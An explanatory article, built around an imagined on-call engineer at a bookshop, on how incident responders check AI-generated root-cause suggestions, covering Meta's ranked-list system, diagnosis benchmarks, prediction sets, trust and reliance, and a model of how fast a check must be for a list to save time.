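# How incident responders check AI suggestions: ranked lists, supporting evidence, withheld answers and trust

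## What happens in an incident, and where does an AI suggestion come in?

In online services, an incident is an unplanned failure, degradation or attack that needs an urgent response. Companies that depend on these services keep engineers on call around the clock. The engineer on call, or responder, diagnoses the incident and decides what to do. At Google, responders must be able to work on live systems within minutes. A growing number of tools read the same data as the responder and suggest a cause or a remedy. Many of these suggestions are wrong, and a responder who follows a wrong one loses time while customers wait.

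Most of the newer tools run on large language models, which are programs that have learned statistical patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write replies to the text they are given. A tool-using agent combines such a model with other software. The software runs the queries or commands that the model writes and returns the results to the model, and this repeats until the model produces an answer or stops.

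The survey *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) divides an incident into six stages. Detection establishes that something is abnormal. Triage groups the alerts and finds an owner for them. Localisation narrows the search to a few services or changes, and diagnosis explains the mechanism. Mitigation stops the harm, whether or not anyone yet understands the cause, and learning uses the incident to improve monitoring and instructions. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) lists only detection, diagnosis, mitigation and postmortem (the written review afterwards). Real incidents rarely follow either order.

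### From the alert to a handful of hypotheses

Ines is on call for the checkout of an imaginary online bookshop. At 03:07 her phone wakes her with an alert that more than 5% of purchases are failing. The alert doesn't give a cause, partly by design. Google's *Incident Management Guide* (Crume, Cepoi and colleagues) advises teams to alert on symptoms that customers feel, because alerts on a system's inner workings break easily and correspond poorly to the harm to users. But such a symptom has many possible causes. *Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with eight engineers and half from published reports, and found none in which the first notification was highly specific.

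By 03:12 Ines has her dashboards open. The payment service takes nine seconds to answer instead of a third of a second. Requests to it have tripled, though the number of shoppers has not changed. The logs, where programs record their activity, are full of timeouts, mixed with the declined cards and missing images that turn up every night. Hochstein (2026), a working reliability engineer, writes in the open letter *Dear researchers* that some errors always occur, so an error that appears during an incident may be unrelated to it, and that responders sometimes cannot tell how many customers the problem affects.

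The change log has two entries from the past half hour. At 02:40 a new version of the recommendation service was released, and at 02:55 colleagues in another time zone changed a setting so that checkout retries five times instead of once when the payment service does not answer. Ines now has four hypotheses. The card network may be slow, the payment service may have too few servers, the new release may be faulty, or the retry setting may be causing the problem.

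Allspaw (2015), in *Trade-Offs Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Lund University, reconstructed a single outage and found that engineers working without AI used three rules of thumb to choose among such hypotheses. They first looked for a recent software change that matched the misbehaviour. When they found none, they widened the search to anything they could imagine contributing. When they had to pick a direction, they took the one that came to mind most easily, because the symptoms resembled a recent incident or an old one that had been hard to diagnose.

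A detailed summary of the thesis, *Trade-offs under pressure* (2020), describes an outage at Etsy, an online marketplace, on 4 December 2014. At 1:06 p.m. reports came in that the homepage had lost its personalised feed. At 1:18 someone noticed that the request filling a sidebar had become very slow, and within a minute the team was debating whether to switch the sidebar off. At 1:24 they suspected a module that displays a featured shop. By 1:32 they had traced the errors to requests about one closed shop. At 1:36 they found the link to that shop in a post on the company's blog and began to suspect a different module, the one that displays blog posts. They took the post down, and by 2:15 they had restored the sidebar without that module. Eight engineers proposed five hypotheses in all, and after each one they looked for a signal that would confirm or refute it.

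The trigger at Etsy was a link to a closed shop, which a search through recent software releases would not have found. Of the thirty incidents in Sillito and Kutomi's collection, new code or configuration triggered ten and infrastructure changes another three. Eleven began when usage grew past some limit, and six when hardware or system software failed. Their interviewees tended to recall notable incidents, so the proportions may not hold for routine ones. Still, checking recent changes is a good first step that often won't reveal the trigger, whether an engineer does it or a tool ranks the changes.

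### Acting before the cause is clear

At 03:24 Ines restores the old retry setting. She cannot explain why a change made at 02:55 did no visible harm until after 03:00, but undoing it takes a minute and she can reapply it tomorrow. By 03:35 purchases go through normally.

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, tells them to get the system working as well as it can in a major outage before looking for the root cause, by diverting traffic or switching parts off if necessary. Hochstein distinguishes this from debugging, since responders will undo a change merely because it coincided with the trouble, which is much weaker evidence than a debugger would accept. His example is an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky. Engineers ended it by making a program connect from randomly chosen local addresses, which allowed more connections.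 They found the true cause only afterwards, when they traced the outage to a new internal service that put fifteen to twenty thousand items into a single request.

Responders diagnose a fault while they manage the disturbance it causes. Surfing Complexity's *Making peace with “root cause” during anomaly response* (2020) quotes the safety researchers David Woods and Erik Hollnagel on this pattern, which is familiar from nuclear plants and operating theatres. A mitigation can also serve as an experiment, since the system's reaction is evidence about the cause. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's cases, the responders noticed a configuration change whose timing closely matched that of a memory leak. They could not see how the change would leak memory, so they left it in place and spent several hours using memory analysis tools. They later wished they had undone the change, which would have ended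 the incident and pointed to the cause.

Acting early is also risky. Another responder in the same collection, trying to speed up the copying of a database, deleted about 300 gigabytes of data, some of it permanently. In another incident, an attempt to undo a faulty configuration produced a combination of settings that nobody had tested together, and this caused a further failure. Sometimes there is also nothing to undo. Rollback, the return to an earlier version, helped resolve five of the thirty incidents, and it was the mitigation for 15.2% of incidents in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025).

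Later that week, the bookshop's engineers review the outage. They find that a nightly sales report starts at 03:00 and slows the payment database for a few minutes. The payment service had handled this for years with one retry, but with five, slow responses triggered new requests faster than the service could clear them, even after the report had finished. Neither the report nor the retry setting would have caused the outage alone.

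Such a result makes "root cause" an awkward term. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, and they allow for several at once. Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012) goes further, arguing that complex systems have no root causes. The term still works in practice for any change, fault or condition that someone must find to explain the incident, as long as nobody expects exactly one. A tool that had named the retry setting would have given Ines all she needed at 03:24, but only half of what the review needed.

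### When the cause may be an attacker

Unlike Ines, a responder to a security incident has to allow for someone working against them. An intruder may erase logs, imitate ordinary traffic, or change tactics after noticing a response, so undoing the latest change may leave the intruder inside. Security teams also sort through many alerts, most of them harmless. Customers soon complain about an outage, but a missed attack can go on doing damage unnoticed, so false reassurance from a tool is more harmful than a false alarm.

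The two kinds of incident can look alike in the first minutes. In November 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, at first mistook its own outage for a very large denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target. Computer Weekly reports that the company made this mistake because its status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down by coincidence, and because the network briefly seemed to recover. The cause was a change to database permissions that doubled the size of an internal file, making it too large for the software to handle. Engineers restored service with an earlier version of the file. Krebs on Security (2025) lists questions to ask afterwards, including who approved the emergency routing changes and whether anyone plans to reverse them, because a hasty mitigation can open a new security hole.

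The opposite confusion also occurs. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about keeping Anthropic's Claude models running, Palcuie describes asking Claude to investigate a rise in server errors one New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to requests with exactly 22 images, then to about 200 accounts sending them, and then to roughly 4,000 accounts opened in the same period. It concluded that the activity was fraud. Palcuie says he would have filed the errors as a bug. This is a single success reported by an Anthropic employee, though he also describes a failure.

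### What a tool can offer, and what it may do

If a tool of this sort had been attached to the alerts on the bookshop night, it could have posted a summary before Ines sat down, listing which purchases were failing, since when, and what had changed beforehand. In *AI-Powered SRE for Autonomous Incident Response*, Dhawan, Madduri and colleagues discuss this stage of an incident on a panel of four practitioners, one of whom heads a company that sells such tools. Alina Astapovich, a platform engineer at the audiobook service Storytel, wants a summary of what is going on and where to start. She also warns that a tool may blame a cluster of machines that the company shut down three years ago and that now appears only in its documentation.

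A few minutes into an incident, the tool can name one cause or, like a system at Meta, a ranked list of several. Suppose Ines gets this list: the recommendation release, the retry setting, too few payment servers. The third is wrong but easy to believe, because requests did triple as the failures began. Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for a similar mistake. When Claude's servers lose a store of saved intermediate results, they must redo the work, so requests and errors rise together. When asked about the graph, Claude attributes the rise to growing demand and recommends more servers. Hochstein says such tools add "yet another signal" to those a responder must already reconcile, and that this signal is sometimes right and sometimes far off, with little in the output to show which.

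Next, the tool can propose a fix, for example by drafting the change that restores the old setting. After recovery, it can draft the review. Palcuie finds Claude useful for this but too quick to settle on a single cause.

All of these are suggestions, because nothing in the bookshop's systems changes until Ines changes it. An action is a change the tool makes itself. Zhao and colleagues grade tools into five levels of authority by the strongest thing each tool does without a new human decision.

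| Level | What the tool does without a new human decision | At the bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores or ranks the data it receives | Ranks services by how abnormal their metrics look |
| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises, explains, recommends | Recommends restoring the old retry setting |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses its own queries, changes nothing | Searches the logs for retries, then reports a cause |
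| L3, supervised operator | Prepares a limited action, and carries it out only after approval | Restores the setting once Ines agrees |
| L4, bounded closed loop | Carries out reversible actions that people approved in advance | Restores the setting while Ines is asleep |

Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, fourteen were copilots and six were read-only investigators. Only two could change anything, and neither came with a controlled comparison of outcomes in live operation. Engineers seem content with that limit for now. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of one diagnosis tool, included interviews with six participants. None proposed full autonomy, and they favoured workflows in which a person approves each command before it runs. Automated actions were causing accidents before language models existed. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe, a partial outage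 made healthy machines fail their automated health checks. The software that distributes traffic then removed all of them, which turned the partial outage into a full one.

However, requiring approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Pavan Madduri, a cloud engineer on the same panel as Astapovich, describes agents that write the change and leave the engineer who was woken up to confirm that it is valid. If the engineer confirms without checking the change, the arrangement is effectively L4.

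### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is Ines's belief that the tool will help. She thinks its ranked list is worth reading because last month the tool led her to an expired certificate. Reliance is acting on the output, as she does when she restores the retry setting because it is on the list.

Verification means finding out whether a suggestion is right. The recommendation release is first on the list, so Ines looks up which servers received it. Only one in ten did, but purchases are failing on all of them, so she rules the release out after two minutes. Rolling it back without checking would have been overreliance, which means accepting wrong output, and she would have waited ten minutes and seen no improvement. Underreliance means rejecting right output. If the wrong first entry had annoyed her, she might have closed the list and spent half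 an hour on the card network, even though the second entry was correct.

How much responders trust a tool can differ from how much they rely on it. A responder who thinks little of the tool may still follow it at three in the morning because they have no better idea, while one who likes it may check every line. Asking engineers what they think of a tool therefore does not reveal what they do with its output. A low opinion of the tool also does not guarantee protection against automation bias, the tendency to give automated output more weight than the other available information warrants.

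## How does a tool produce a ranked list of likely causes?

Ines had two recent changes to consider. At a large company, thousands of changes may precede an incident, and a tool has to discard nearly all of them before a responder can use the list. In 2024 Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, described a system that does this for the shared repository that holds its web code. Its language model is small and old by today's standards, but its two-step method is still common. Rules that need little computation shorten the list, and then a model ranks the remaining changes.

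### From thousands of code changes to five

The rules narrow the changes to a few hundred, using facts such as which team owns the relevant code and directories and which code the affected systems call when they run. Meta reports no significant loss of accuracy at this step, but later steps cannot recover a change that the rules discard.

Meta's software sends the remaining changes to a language model, the version of Llama 2 with seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Several hundred changes are too many for one request to this model, so Meta uses a method it calls election to rank them. The software sends at most 20 changes per request and has the model pick the five most likely causes. It then groups the changes the model picked into new requests and repeats the process until five are left.

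Suppose the rules leave 300 changes. The first round takes 15 requests of 20 changes each and keeps five from each request, leaving 75. The second round takes four requests and leaves 20, and a final request reduces those to five, so the whole election takes 20 requests. The true cause has to be selected in all three rounds. If its chance were 80% each time, it would reach the final list in only about half of investigations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Its chance can be lower if it happens to be in the same request as several other plausible changes.

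Meta first continued the model's general training on internal wikis, questions and answers, and code to expose it to the company's vocabulary. It then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of one particular task. About 5,000 examples came from past investigations with known causes. Each example gave details of between two and 20 changes, including the true cause, along with what people knew when the investigation began, such as its title and the observed impact. That starting information is very limited, but a responder has no more at the start of an incident. Meta says this fine-tuning contributed most to its result.

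The ordering comes from log probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the log probability is the logarithm of that number. If the model gives a probability of 0.20 to an answer naming the retry setting and 0.05 to one naming the recommendation release, the log probabilities are about −1.6 and −3.0, so the retry setting ranks higher. Meta scored the possible culprits this way and used the scores to create more training examples, in which the model had to produce a ranked list with the true cause at the top. After another round of fine-tuning, the model could write such lists on request. The score measures how likely the model is to write a given answer, which may rise and fall with the chance that the change caused the incident but is not the same as that chance.

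### What the figure of 42% means

Meta backtested the system by running it on past investigations, using only the information available when each one began. In 42% of them, the true cause was among the five changes the system suggested. This measure is called top-five accuracy. More generally, top-k accuracy is the share of incidents in which the true cause is among the first k candidates.

The 42% is the share of investigations in which the true cause appeared among the five suggestions, not the share of suggestions that were correct. If every investigation had a single cause, 100 investigations would produce 500 suggestions, and 42 of those, or about 8%, would be correct. The remaining 58 lists would contain no correct entry. Meta does not report how often the true cause came first.

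The result also comes from one code repository, and the system searched code changes, so it would have missed a trigger like the one at Etsy. Meta does not compare the system with a simpler rule, such as listing the five latest changes to the affected code, or with what its engineers would have found on their own, so the figure does not measure time saved. Some of the 42 causes may have been obvious to the person on call, and someone would have had to spend time ruling out each of the 58 lists that did not contain the cause.

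Meta acknowledges that the system can suggest wrong causes and mislead engineers, and it describes two safeguards. Responders can reproduce a result independently to validate it, and the system tries to detect low-confidence answers and withhold them, which Meta calls "sacrificing reach in favor of precision". Meta doesn't report the confidence threshold, the share of incidents for which responders see a list, or the share of shown answers that are right. It also doesn't say whether the 42% includes lists that the system would have withheld. Without this information, outsiders can't work out how reliable the lists shown to responders were.

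### Investigations that engineers write in advance

In December 2025 Meta described DrP, a platform that had been in production for more than five years. An engineer who knows a service writes the steps of an investigation as a program, called an analyzer. Ready-made libraries handle the statistics, such as finding anomalies or measurements that moved together. An analyzer can call the analyzer for another service that its own service depends on. An alert can start the analyzer automatically, and the findings appear with the alert. Other programs can then act on the findings, for example by drafting a code change to mitigate the problem.

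More than 300 teams use DrP, which has about 2,000 analyzers and runs about 50,000 analyses a day. Meta says DrP has cut the mean time to resolve incidents by 20–80%. Meta does not explain in its announcement what it compared to get this range, and some of the reduction may come from improvements teams made to their monitoring and instructions while writing analyzers. Still, unlike the 42% figure, this claim is about responders at work. DrP also backtests analyzers during code review, before anyone relies on them.

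An analyzer's steps are ordinary code that a responder can read, but each analyzer covers only the failures its author thought of. An analyzer for Ines's payment service might check the database and the card network but miss a retry setting in checkout because nobody expected a problem there.

### Two ways to miss the cause

A tool can fail because the true cause never reaches the ranking stage, or because the tool ranks it too low. Top-k accuracy, which is how often the cause is among the first k answers, doesn't distinguish between these failures. Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, therefore measured retrieval and reranking separately. Retrieval is how often the cause is among the candidates, and reranking is how often a cause that is among them ends up in the first k. Multiplying the two rates gives top-k accuracy. On failures in Train Ticket, a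 demonstration booking system, the cause was among 15 candidates in 91% of cases. A language model ranked it first in 72% of those, so its first answer was correct in about 65% of all cases. For a water treatment plant, the figures were 67% and 32%, which gives 21%.

Meta published only the combined success rate of its rules and its election, which was 42%. If the rules kept the true cause in 90% of investigations, the election then kept it in 47% of those, and a better model would help most. If the rules kept it in only 60%, the election kept it in 70% of those, and improving the rules would be more promising.

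Muhammad and colleagues tested a retrieval rule that keeps the 15 candidates whose measurements have risen furthest above normal. These included the cause in 98–100% of cases on online services, but in only 35–64% on water systems and building controls. In 43 of the 53 misses on those systems, the cause's own signal had dropped, switched state or stayed the same. The researchers attribute the good results on online services to engineers creating the test failures deliberately, for instance by overloading a processor, which makes the faulty service's own measurements rise sharply.

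Online services can also fail without such a rise. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which calls from an online shop's cart to its inventory service began to fail. The cart reported more and more errors, but inventory reported none because no requests reached it. Two statistical methods that look for the largest rise ranked inventory's measurement second to last among 373. Flow-of-Action, a published diagnosis agent, followed a built-in procedure that never reads logs, and named the cart as the cause. A simpler agent, which wrote its own database queries, found 1,291 log lines in which the cart's connections to inventory had failed. It then confirmed that inventory's traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and named inventory as the cause.

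### What diagnosis agents score in 2026

Agents like these have overtaken Meta's 2024 design in research, and their scores have risen quickly. OpenRCA, a public benchmark, contains 335 real failures with 68 gigabytes of logs, metrics and traces (records of how requests travel between services). *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that the best model in the original evaluation solved about 11% of the failures. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, cite scores of 34–47% on the benchmark's three datasets for a later system, RCAFlow. An answer gets full marks only if every requested detail is right, which can include the component, the type of fault and the starting time to within 60 seconds.

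Much of that gain depends on knowledge of the particular system. Without its knowledge base, RCAFlow falls to 10–16%. Gopal and Krishnan derived rules from an agent's failures on one deployment of an online marketplace and gave them to the agent on a sister deployment. The share of fully solved cases there rose from 14.1% to 35.9%. With rules written by hand, the share was 24.4%. Scores were higher without a general five-step procedure for working through the evidence, though not by a statistically reliable margin.

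Bi and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, using 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and IBM's ITBench. Simple programs that let a language model decide how to investigate, or gave it all the evidence at once, named a true cause first in 65–77% of cases, averaged over three mid-priced models. Five published agents with more prescribed steps reached 16–53%, and statistical and causal methods reached 6–39%. The best single run, which used the coding agent Codex with the model GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 88.9% and took 277 seconds per case. A faster combination reached 85.6% in 45 seconds per case.

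These numbers come from tidier cases than an on-call engineer faces. Each method received the period of the incident and a list of the system's components. Bi and colleagues had also excluded cases with several faults at once, with missing data, or with no trace of the fault in the records. Scores also varied between identical runs. Three runs of Codex with a weaker model over the same 90 cases scored 62%, 69% and 76%, while the spread with GPT-6.1 Sol was about one point.

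Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, tested agents under harder conditions, injecting 90 kinds of failure into live systems and letting the agents both diagnose and repair them. Diagnoses were correct in 38.1–72.6% of runs, depending on the agent, the model and whether the researchers added unrelated disturbances, which lowered every agent's diagnosis score. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it. The models were older than those in the study by Bi and colleagues, which may explain part of the gap in results.

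In one group of scenarios, which closely resembles the bookshop outage, an aggressive retry setting and a brief overload together cause the failure. No agent identified both causes. Like a responder, an agent can still end an incident it has misunderstood. The repair worked in 22–62% of cases after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68–89% after a correct one.

A score also depends on how the benchmark treats extra answers. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a set of 59 diagnosis tasks, gives zero to an answer that omits any true cause. If the answer includes them all, its score is the share of submitted entries that are correct. The best model scored 47% at launch in May 2026. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. The table shows the results of applying three scoring rules to the list Ines saw, which named the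 recommendation release, the retry setting and too few payment servers, in that order.

| Scoring rule | If the retry setting is the only true cause | If the sales report is also a true cause |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 0 | 0 |
| Top-five accuracy, where any true cause counts | 1 | 1 |
| ITBench-AA | 1/3 | 0 |

The same list can therefore count as a complete success or a complete failure, and percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared directly. A high average score also doesn't establish which tool suits a given company. Hu (2026), in *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, chose between diagnosis methods by their results on other systems, then checked the choice on a system left out of the comparison. This picked the worse method for up to five of 11 systems, and that method scored as much as 24.8 percentage points below the better one. To learn how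 well a tool ranks causes on its own services, a team needs to test it on its own past incidents.

A tool can also name the right cause by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) reports that OpenRCA 2.0, a revised version of the benchmark, showed that many correct identifications had no proper support in the evidence. Scores based only on the name count these as successes.

### What a list adds to a single answer

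A tool that showed only its first choice would have given Ines nothing useful. A list also shows the alternatives, which raises the question of how often they matter.

Bi and colleagues do not report top-five accuracy, because some tools return one answer and others return many. Their second score gives partial credit for lower places, with half for a cause in second place, a third for one in third place, and so on. Codex averaged 77.2% for its first answer and 80.6% on this score. Leaving aside the three cases with two causes, the 3.4-point gap means the true cause was lower on the list in roughly 7 to 17 cases out of 100. The gain is modest, but it comes from cases in which a single answer would have misled the responder.

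A list of five entries may also contain fewer than five hypotheses, because entries can repeat the same suspicion. In the scoring by Bi and colleagues, a second running copy of the same service adds nothing to a list when the answer key names services. A responder should discount such an entry too.

Most research on people who choose from lists uses tasks other than incident response. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each participant had to identify either the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a social media comment, or the type of a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a set of answers whose size varied with the model's uncertainty.

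The varying sets came from conformal prediction, a method that uses past cases to decide how many answers to show. To apply it to incidents, a team could take 99 past incidents and, for each, subtract from one the probability the tool gave to the true cause. A higher result means the tool did worse on that incident. For sets that should contain the true cause 90% of the time, the team would sort the results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that result is 0.85, the tool shows every candidate with a probability above 0.15. An incident with one candidate at 0.90 then produces a single answer, while one with candidates at 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 produces three. The 90% is an average over all incidents and holds only if new incidents resemble the old ones, which is hard to satisfy in systems that change every day.

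On all three tasks, people who saw sets of varying length were more accurate than people who always saw three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Both kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often, so the benefit came from shorter sets and from the information their length gave. Always seeing three answers made people more accurate than having no help on the emotion and name tasks, but not reliably on the photograph task. Neither kind of set made people consistently faster.

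For emotions, the three fixed answers included the right one 94.4% of the time, but people who saw them chose correctly only 55.4% of the time. Varying sets raised this to 59.1%. The model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time, so these participants would have done better by always choosing it, if they had known which answer it was. High top-k accuracy does not guarantee good decisions if the person cannot tell which candidate is right.

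Cresswell and colleagues hid the model's ordering, so participants did not know its first choice. The trial therefore cannot show whether people anchor on the first entry, meaning they stay focused on it even when a later one fits the evidence better. Anchoring is plausible during incidents because engineers at Etsy sometimes followed whatever explanation came to mind most easily, and a ranked list gives them an easy one at the top. But the order is also useful, and without it Ines would have to check candidates at random.

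The trial also did not include a group that saw only the model's best answer. Cresswell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller that compared single answers with sets. However, its researchers hand-picked images to highlight cases such as those where the single answer was wrong, which favours the sets. Straitouri and colleagues propose requiring experts to choose from the set. They first tested this on simulated experts. The only comparison in a follow-up with people was between those who had to choose from the set and those who could look beyond it. Responders need to be able to look beyond the list whenever the true cause may be missing from it.

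Muhammad and colleagues nevertheless recommend a short ranked list, with the evidence beside each candidate, over a single answer because they worry about automation bias. The precaution is sensible, but they did not test it on operators.

The trial's participants had good reason to trust their sets, which contained the right answer more than 90% of the time. The researchers told them this and showed them the correct answer after every decision. Participants chose from the three fixed answers 94–99% of the time. Meta's 2024 lists of five omitted the right answer in 58 of 100 investigations, so responders who treated those lists the same way would have been choosing among wrong answers in those cases.

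## Why does it matter how quickly a suggestion can be checked?

Palcuie gave his talk about Claude on 17 March 2026 at QCon London, a conference for senior software engineers. In an interview for the conference website, he said that a language model on call sometimes finds the problem faster than the engineer and "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior". He gave examples of both in the talk.

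When the servers lose their cache of saved results, Claude overconfidently attributes the outage to growing demand. On the graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. Palcuie can add his correction to Claude's standing instructions, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with causation in incidents the instructions don't cover. He recognises this outage because he has seen it so often, but he says a new member of the team would immediately be swayed.

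The newcomer needs a quick way to test the explanation. If demand had really grown, customers would be sending more prompts. If the cache had been lost, they would be sending about as many as before, and only the servers' internal work would have increased. Someone who knows to compare the number of prompts with the amount of internal work could probably settle the question in a minute or two, while someone who doesn't could spend half an hour adding servers.

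In the fraud case, on New Year's Eve 2025, Claude was right about something Palcuie would have missed. He says he would not have called out the account-abuse team on a holiday. Claude's conclusion surprised him, but an engineer could check it by repeating the counts Claude had taken from the company's records. Another 3,800 accounts had the same email pattern as the accounts sending the faulty requests but had not sent any, and new accounts had been appearing at nine a minute.

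Newcomers can benefit too. In another incident, a colleague who had not yet trained for on-call work gave Claude the logs of a crashing program. Claude found the file, the line number and the error message before Palcuie had finished reading two pages of logs. A responder can check an answer like that by opening the file.

These incidents involved older models. The errors on New Year's Eve came from the Claude Opus 4.5 service, though Palcuie does not name the model that investigated them. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that by November 2026 Anthropic had released both models and was recommending Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. A current model may well read the cache graph correctly, but the benchmark scores of 2026 suggest that it will still be wrong often enough that the time needed to check its suggestions matters.

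### When a list saves time

A simple example illustrates roughly how quick a check has to be. All its numbers are assumptions except the 42%, which comes from Meta's backtest. Suppose a responder without a tool needs 40 minutes to find the cause. The tool gives her a list of five candidates, which includes the cause 42% of the time. When it does, the cause is equally likely to be in any position. She checks the candidates in order, and each check takes *c* minutes and always gives the right answer. If all five candidates fail, she begins the full 40-minute search.

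When the cause is on the list, she finds it after three checks on average. When it isn't, she makes five checks and then searches for 40 minutes. Her expected time in minutes is therefore:

0.42 × 3*c* + 0.58 × (5*c* + 40) = 4.16*c* + 23.2

With the list, the average is below 40 minutes only if each check takes under about 4 minutes (16.8 ÷ 4.16). Ines needed two minutes to rule out the recommendation release. At that speed, the list reduces the average from 40 minutes to 31.5. At eight minutes per check, it increases the average to 56.5, so she would do better to ignore the list.

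Most of the checking time goes on lists that don't contain the cause, which account for 2.9 of the average 4.16 checks. Putting the candidates in a better order therefore has a limited effect. *Log-Insight* (Garcia-Hernandez, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a log-analysis tool at Huawei ten times on each of 11 past incidents. When the tool found the cause, the cause's average position in the list was 1.45. Using that figure in the model instead of an average position of 3 raises the limit on time per check from 4 minutes to only 4.8. Including the cause more often makes a bigger difference. If 90% of lists contained it, in random order, each check could take up to 11 minutes. A tool can increase that share by withholding its most doubtful lists.

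The limit also depends on how long the search would take without the tool, and with Meta's 42% it is about a tenth of that time. *KRCA* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, took about 52 minutes on average to locate a cause before the company introduced a diagnosis tool. That would allow about 5 minutes per check. If an engineer could solve an incident alone in ten minutes, each check would have to take less than one minute. Kuaishou estimated that one outage cost it $5,200 a minute in lost sales. At that rate, checking five wrong suggestions for four minutes each would cost $104,000 in sales before the engineers began their own search.

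The responder also loses time if the list arrives late. Log-Insight took 27 seconds on average. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an agent that investigates failures in the company's system for testing and releasing code. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. If the responder in the model had spent those 14 minutes on her own search, she would have 26 minutes left, and the limit would fall to 2.6 minutes per check.

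There is little evidence on how long real checks take. Garcia-Hernandez and colleagues say that engineers can verify the figures in Log-Insight's reports with a database query in under 30 seconds, but they don't present this as the result of a timed study. The query also verifies only part of the suggestion. In their example, one machine appears in 15.3% of the error records and in none of the records of successful requests. An engineer can use the query to confirm those percentages, but not to establish whether the machine caused the errors.

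Kuaishou's figures suggest that responders had little time to check the tool's answers. After the company introduced the tool, the average time to locate a cause fell to 11.8 minutes. Jiang and colleagues also report that the tool was right in 82% of 483 emergency incidents. If the other 18% had still taken 52 minutes, they would have added 9.4 minutes to the average. That leaves 2.4 minutes for running the tool, which can take almost three minutes, and for checking its answer. The incidents it got wrong may have been short, or timing may have stopped when the tool named a service. The two figures also cover different sets of incidents, and the before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes at Kuaishou may explain some of the improvement.

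### When the check is wrong

A newcomer who checks Claude's capacity explanation against the graph will quickly see that requests did double, which appears to confirm the wrong cause.

Suppose that a check of a wrong candidate mistakenly confirms it one time in ten, and that the responder then loses 30 minutes before she resumes the search. She checks an average of two wrong candidates when the cause is on the list and five when it isn't, or 3.74 overall. The mistakes add 3.74 × 0.1 × 30 = 11.2 minutes to the expected time, raising it to 4.16*c* + 34.4. The list now saves time only if a check takes less than about 1.3 minutes, so Ines's two-minute checks would be too slow.

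| Minutes per check | Expected minutes if checks never err | Expected minutes if one wrong candidate in ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 38.6 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 42.7 |
| 3 | 35.7 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 39.8 | 51.1 |

A three-minute check that is never wrong is therefore better than a one-minute check that passes one wrong candidate in ten. If the check passed 15% of wrong candidates, the list would save no time even if checks were instant. Rejecting the true cause does less damage here because the responder checks far more wrong candidates than right ones. If she rejected the true cause one time in ten and made no other mistakes, the limit would fall only from 4 minutes to about 3.6.

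The engineer who built Anthropic's agent says he made the mistake of assuming something from a configuration file before looking at the measurements. Claude then added a lesson to the log it reads before each investigation: "Config tells you what could go wrong; metrics tell you what did." Ines can read in the change log that checkout now retries five times, which makes the retry setting a plausible cause. Counting the retries in the logs takes longer but would show whether they account for the extra requests.

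### What a failed list can teach

The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that the responder learns nothing from five failed checks. When Ines found that purchases were also failing on servers without the recommendation release, she ruled out every other change that had reached only the servers with the release.

A wrong answer can also point in the right direction. *Diviner* (Ghosh, 2026) reports on an agent for Meta's recommendation and ranking systems that named the exact cause in 45% of scored investigations and gave a useful direction in 60%. If the 60% includes the 45%, about a quarter of the inexact answers were still useful. In the model, the limit would rise from 4 minutes to 4.4 if a quarter of failed lists shortened the remaining search by ten minutes, and to 5.4 if every failed list did.

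Ghosh also found that the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower in incidents where engineers had Diviner's help. In the model, a tool that is right 45% of the time can't save more than 45% of the search, even with instant checks. The inexact answers may explain the larger reduction, but the incidents with Diviner's help may also have been easier. The comparison is observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

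### Checking in parallel

The model also has one person checking one candidate at a time. If five responders each took a candidate, they would finish the list in *c* minutes, and the list would save time as long as each check took less than 16.8 minutes. Total working time would rise because they would do all five checks instead of stopping once one succeeded. Someone would also have to wake the other four and explain the problem. If that took ten minutes, the limit would fall to 6.8 minutes.

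Software can do some of this work without waking anyone. Anthropic's agent starts several others to investigate different services and data sources at the same time, then combines their findings in one report. The engineer still has to judge the report, and the company acknowledges that Claude isn't always right the first time.

### Undoing a change as a check

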